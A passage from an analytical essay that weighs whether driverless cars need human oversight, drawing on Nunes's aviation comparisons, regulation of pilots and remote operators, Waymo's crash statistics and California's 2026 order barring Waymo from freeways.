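Nunes has also questioned how regulators decide who is fit to operate a safety-critical machine. In the Washington Post, Nunes doubted the effectiveness of the American rule that airline pilots need at least 1,500 flying hours, according to MIT News. Congress introduced the rule after a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, killing 50 people, according to Time (2023). Before then, regional airlines commonly hired pilots with as few as 250 hours, according to *How the 1,500-Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety* (2026) by ALPA, the pilots' union, which strongly supports the rule.

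The crash itself is the best evidence for Nunes's doubt, because both Colgan pilots had more than 1,500 hours and the rule would not have kept either of them out of the cockpit. View from the Wing's *How The 1,500 Hour Rule To Become A Commercial Pilot Compromises Safety* adds that many new pilots now build up their hours in single-engine aircraft in good weather, which is poor practice for an airliner in trouble. Total hours therefore don't show much about what a pilot has practised, though a pilot with 250 hours may well be worse than one with 1,500.

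The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, disagrees. In 2022 it refused to let Republic Airways hire co-pilots with 750 flight hours who had completed the airline's own training programme, saying this would reduce safety (Koenig, 2022).

Extending Nunes's doubt to remote operators is an inference, since no source was found in which Nunes does so. If the doubt does extend to them, a regulator should test what operators can do and give less weight to how long they have driven or sat at a desk. In Nunes's own study of air traffic controllers, long experience appeared to protect the older controllers' performance, but it was experience of the job they were tested on. Years of ordinary driving give a person little practice in judging a street through a distant car's cameras, seconds after being asked for help.

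Companies already use both kinds of evidence. Aurora requires five years of driving history, and Tesla requires a licence held for at least three years. May Mobility also scores trainees on policy knowledge and in simulations, then supervises them as they work with live vehicles, first off public roads and later on them. Motional's training takes about 60 days. By the reasoning above, a simulator test is more informative to a regulator than a driving record if the test includes delayed video, several requests in quick succession and advice that would be dangerous to give.

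The same reasoning applies to the dispute over American licences. Markey's office asked whether the operator in the school bus case held one. A licence is some evidence that a person knows when to stop for a school bus, but testing every operator on this, wherever they work, would give better evidence.

### Who approves the machine?

The United States regulates aircraft and cars differently. The Federal Aviation Administration must approve an airliner's design before airlines can carry passengers in it. Car makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the road safety regulator can test the cars later and order a recall. Those standards were developed for equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, so a car can meet them even if its software drives badly.

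In a 2018 Nature comment, Nunes and co-authors wrote that driverless cars "should be treated much like aircraft", by which they meant that people must stay involved. No source was found in which Nunes asks for aircraft-style approval of car designs. The co-authors did complain that no law specified how much training a car's software needed before anyone could call it safe. Ladkin thought this complaint too weak, arguing that the law didn't specify an amount because engineers didn't know how much was enough either. Aerospace researchers, Ladkin said, had worked on the same question for at least two decades without getting far. If Ladkin is right, moving cars to the aviation system would give a regulator the power to approve software without a reliable way of judging it. Approval can fail even for software of a familiar kind, as it did with the 737 MAX.

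California's system falls between the two. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to run a commercial service. For ordinary cars, it must complete 50,000 miles at each stage. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

The mileage requirement has the same weakness as the 1,500-hour rule. A car that covered 50,000 miles without a crash could still have a true rate as high as one crash every 17,000 miles, at the usual 95% confidence level. The safety case therefore has to provide most of the evidence of safety, and if a service relies on remote staff, it should include how they perform.

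### Have regulators ever approved unsupervised algorithms?

In the 2019 Nature column, Nunes wrote that regulators in the United States and elsewhere had never approved safety-critical algorithms without "some accompanying human oversight". Lille opened a metro line without drivers in 1983, and many cities have followed. These lines are consistent with the claim, because controllers watch them from an operations room and can stop the trains. But the controllers do not supervise each braking decision. Automatic protection systems keep the trains apart, and they work faster than a controller could.

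Emergency landing systems for small aircraft are harder to reconcile with Nunes's claim. In 2020 the Federal Aviation Administration approved Garmin's Autoland on a Piper aircraft. If the pilot collapses, a passenger can press a button, and the system selects an airport, flies there and lands. Air traffic controllers receive automatic radio messages and can clear other aircraft out of the way, but they cannot fly the plane. The approval shows that a regulator will accept an algorithm with no capable supervisor when the alternative is worse, in this case an aircraft that nobody on board can fly. It came a year after Nunes's column, so it doesn't mean the claim was false when Nunes wrote it.

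Driverless cars are the most relevant test of Nunes's claim. California first permitted driverless testing and deployment on 2 April 2018, more than a year before his column, according to the California State Assembly (2026). The claim still held, because test cars without a safety driver needed a remote operator who could take over the driving in an emergency, as IEEE Spectrum's *Self-Driving Trucks Will Always Need People* explains.

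Waymo's present service is a much harder case for the claim. The company says its remote operators neither watch the cars nor drive them. Answering a car's requests may count as "accompanying human oversight", in which case California has kept to the pattern that Nunes described. But if oversight requires a person who could notice a failure that the car has missed, the state already allows a taxi service without it.

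## Does the comparison between aircraft and cars hold?

Nunes uses aviation to argue that people should stay in charge of driverless cars, so the argument depends on how closely driving resembles flying. The two differ in several ways, but some of the differences strengthen the argument.

### Flying and driving

The crew of an airliner at cruising height often has minutes to deal with a fault, while a car's driver has seconds. Pilots can run short of time too. Hart's *What Can Self-Driving Cars Learn From Aviation?* describes a 2013 landing at San Francisco by a pilot who seldom landed by hand. The aircraft got too low and too slow, and hit the seawall short of the runway. But airliners spend most of a flight far from anything they could hit. Michael Jackson argued in an exchange with Ladkin that the constant readiness needed to supervise a car on the road is "beyond human capacities". This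 counts against the strong claim, that a person must be able to take control when automation fails, because someone who can't act in time isn't much of a safeguard. But it doesn't make the car safer, and if nobody can take over in time, the software has to be good enough to manage without human help.

A car can also stop, but an aircraft in flight can't. Hart writes that all automation fails sooner or later, so designers should make it fail safely or, if they can't guarantee that, must make sure the operator finds out in time to take over. An airliner whose autopilot fails still needs someone to fly and land it, but a car can often pull over. This is a strong reason to doubt that we can infer much about whether cars will need drivers from the fact that airliners still have pilots.

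Stopping can also be dangerous. Driverless cars froze during a power cut in San Francisco, according to Highways News' *Waymo and Tesla defend AV safety record as US Congress examines standards*. In Wuhan, China, about 100 Baidu robotaxis suddenly stopped and left some passengers stranded in fast-moving traffic, according to a Semafor report that a reader quoted on Marc Gunther's newsletter. A car also has to detect a problem before it can respond by stopping.

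Unlike pilots, car owners usually get no training in their vehicle's automation. Some car makers also send out frequent software updates, so a car may not behave as it did when its owner learned to use it. This is a good argument against relying on owners as supervisors, but not against relying on trained remote operators.

The disorder of roads supports Nunes's argument. Hart points out that automation works best where everything is automated, as on an airport shuttle train, and that aircraft operate in a much more structured environment than cars. In 2018 Matthew Squair, who was on the same mailing list as Ladkin, proposed testing driverless cars in street traffic in Djibouti, at a temporary rush-hour roundabout in Marseille and on the California freeway system. He predicted that true driverless cars would stay "just five years away" for much longer. That was too pessimistic about robotaxis,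 because a company can choose where its cars drive. Waymo has avoided much of the disorder by starting in a few mapped cities with little snow.

One failure in an airliner can kill hundreds of people, whereas a car crash usually endangers only a few. A regulator might therefore tolerate more failures per car than per aircraft. But thousands of driverless cars can run the same software, so an error can recur across the fleet before anyone corrects it.

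Automation could also save far more lives on the roads than in the air. American airlines have gone years at a time without a passenger death, by Hart's account, so removing pilots could save very few lives. Crashes on American roads killed 39,254 people in 2024, according to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*. Even an imperfect machine could save many lives if it drove better than the people it replaced.

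### Learned software

Ladkin objected that the Nature comment by Nunes and colleagues compared "apples with oranges". Driverless cars depend on deep neural networks, software that learns its behaviour from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal settings. Commercial aircraft systems do not use them. If that is right, the history of pilots supervising autopilots is evidence about a different kind of machine from a driverless car.

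Ladkin sketched an argument that a supporter of driverless cars might make, without endorsing it. The supporter could say that airliners keep their pilots because aviation is heavily and conservatively regulated and refuses to use neural networks, even though they worked fairly well in research. On that view, the pilot's presence reflects the industry's caution and is weak evidence of what newer software could do alone.

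The same difference can strengthen Nunes's worry. Nunes and the co-authors called these algorithms "inherently unpredictable" because even a designer can't know how a car will behave in every circumstance. Ladkin doubted that engineers could assess such software at all. The safety standard IEC 61508 requires almost sixty documents for safety-related software, and Ladkin wrote that most of them would be useless or impossible to write for a car run by neural networks. Regulators who want a person to supervise software that engineers can check have more reason to want one when engineers can't check it.

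Squair, replying on the same list as Ladkin, joked that the unpredictable algorithms sounded like "those pesky unpredictable human beings". An examiner watches a sample of a new driver's driving, and insurers later look at their crashes, but nobody verifies the driver's brain. If a car drives enough miles, we can measure how often it crashes without being able to predict what it will do next. Waymo's cars had not driven nearly enough miles without a safety driver in 2018, but they have now.

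### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has compared its cars' crash record with that of human drivers, using 271.3 million miles its cars drove with nobody at the wheel up to the end of June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. That is about 180 crashes, where human drivers would have had over 1,000 in the same distance. Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, about 3 instead of an estimated 58.

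The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the areas where Waymo operates, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo estimates their crash rate from police records and official mileage figures. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. People don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for them. The size of that adjustment is uncertain, but without it the reduction would still be about three-quarters.

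The count includes any crash in which someone was hurt, inside or outside the Waymo car, whoever was at fault. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, such as when a driver swerves to avoid a stopped robotaxi and hits someone else. The comparison does not adjust for time of day, and it gives no separate result for deaths because the cars have driven too few miles. The national rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles would produce about three deaths over this distance, so a count of one or six could easily be due to chance.

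Waymo's safety claims deserve scrutiny because, as Streetsblog NYC (2026) complained, all ten authors behind them work for the company. But Waymo publishes its data, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, has made its own comparison. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024.

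The IIHS researchers also compared all crashes that a person would typically report to the police, and found a smaller reduction of 68%. It was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo did slightly worse than people. The researchers still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for them, and Waymo's record does not show whether their cars are safe.

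The average driver is fairly easy to beat. A study of insurance claims, which Waymo cites, found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars over 25 million miles than for human drivers in recent car models. The comparison with recent models answers the objection that Waymo is only safer than old cars, but some of those drivers were presumably drunk or distracted. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder test, but Waymo says nobody has good mileage figures for them.

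All these figures describe cars that can call on remote staff, and Waymo says remote assistance is part of the reason it could expand safely. The data can't show how the cars would perform without it, so they are compatible with the modest claim that people will stay somewhere in the system. But they are strong evidence against the strong claim, at least on city streets, because Waymo's remote staff neither watch the cars nor drive them in traffic.

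### The freeway order

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. Six days earlier, three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another Waymo car approached traffic that the highway patrol was holding back while officers cleared debris. The car edged towards a gap near the patrol cars and paused, then returned to the queue after officers closed the gap, according to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. Waymo said the construction zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended its freeway driving elsewhere.

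The order is consistent with the crash figures, which exclude freeways and wouldn't count a car that drives through a work zone without crashing. Crash rates miss dangers that caused no harm because of luck or other people's quick reactions. In *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) raises the related worry that a robotaxi could be safer than human drivers in normal conditions but still behave badly in unusual ones.

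In The Independent, Nunes warned about cars meeting situations that their training had not covered. Road works are hardly such a situation, and Waymo already knew about this particular failure. In April, its cars had driven past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. In ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), Elliot Slade, a passenger on Route 101 that month, recalled that the car went through the cones and "then sped up straight away".

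Waymo then stopped freeway driving and recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles for an update meant to help them recognise construction zones and slow down in them. It began returning to freeways on 25 June. The DMV stressed that the November incidents came after these corrections, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

The May failures better fit another of Nunes's warnings, that parts of a complex system can interact in unexpected ways. Waymo told the federal regulator that its software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The software could wrongly rank avoiding hazards above staying out of closed lanes, though both are sensible aims. Neither Waymo's statement nor the DMV's explains the cause in November, but foreseeing the problem and writing a fix had not ended it.

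A remote operator probably couldn't have kept the cars out. A car that doesn't recognise a closure won't request help with it. Even if it did, at 65 miles an hour it would travel about 290 metres in the ten seconds an answer might take. An attentive driver in the seat could have seen the cones and would have had a much better chance of keeping the car out. This is better evidence for the strong claim than anything in Waymo's record on city streets.

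Remote staff could still have helped after a car had entered, and NHTSA's recall report lists more remote assistance in construction zones among Waymo's changes. People watching the whole fleet, a job closer to an air traffic controller's than to a pilot's, might do more. They could mark a planned closure on the cars' maps, or reroute other cars as soon as the first one went in. Three cars entered the closure on 5 November. If they entered a few minutes apart, one alert person could have kept the later ones out.

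### Perfect, or better than people?

In 2018 Nunes wrote that taking people out of driving demands "a guarantee of technological perfection". No source was found in which Nunes has revised or restated this position since 2024. R Street Institute's *The true flaw of driverless cars isn’t the tech* quotes an undated remark from Nunes's time at MIT, "Driverless does not mean humanless", but the remark claims only that driverless cars still involve people.

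A less literal version of this standard, which asks a driverless car to be much safer than the average human driver, is easier to defend. An error in shared software can put many people at risk at once. An average can also hide who bears the risk, since fewer crashes at city junctions do not protect someone repairing a freeway. Waymo does not treat a lower crash rate as proof that a car is safe enough. It says it releases software only after a separate assessment has found no unreasonable risk.

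The case for the lower standard, being safer than human drivers, is that more people will die if we wait for a higher one. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a neurosurgeon who compares driverless cars to a medical treatment so effective that researchers end the trial early, because it would be wrong to keep giving anyone the placebo. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. In February 2026 Waymo said its cars were driving more than four million miles a week. At the crash rates above, that means roughly 650 fewer injury crashes a year than average drivers would have over the same distance.

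The medical comparison also suggests a limit. A successful trial supports giving the treatment to patients like those in the trial. Waymo's published results come from city streets, so they are a good reason to allow more driverless cars there but a much weaker reason to allow them on freeways.

"Safer than human drivers" compares a driverless car with an ordinary driver, but Nunes's alternative is a self-driving car supervised by a person. That might be safer than either, or less safe if the supervisor sometimes intervenes wrongly. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a supervisor who prevented half of them would still increase injury crashes overall by causing more than one new one every three million miles. Preventing half could be difficult, because 88 of the roughly 180 crashes were front-to-rear, and a supervisor can do little when another driver runs into the back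 of the car. Supervisors would also make rides more expensive, so some passengers would drive themselves instead.

For now, California lets Waymo keep driving on city streets, but the company must show the DMV that it has fixed the problem before it returns to the freeways. This approach is stricter than judging the whole service by its average crash rate, but it doesn't require perfection.
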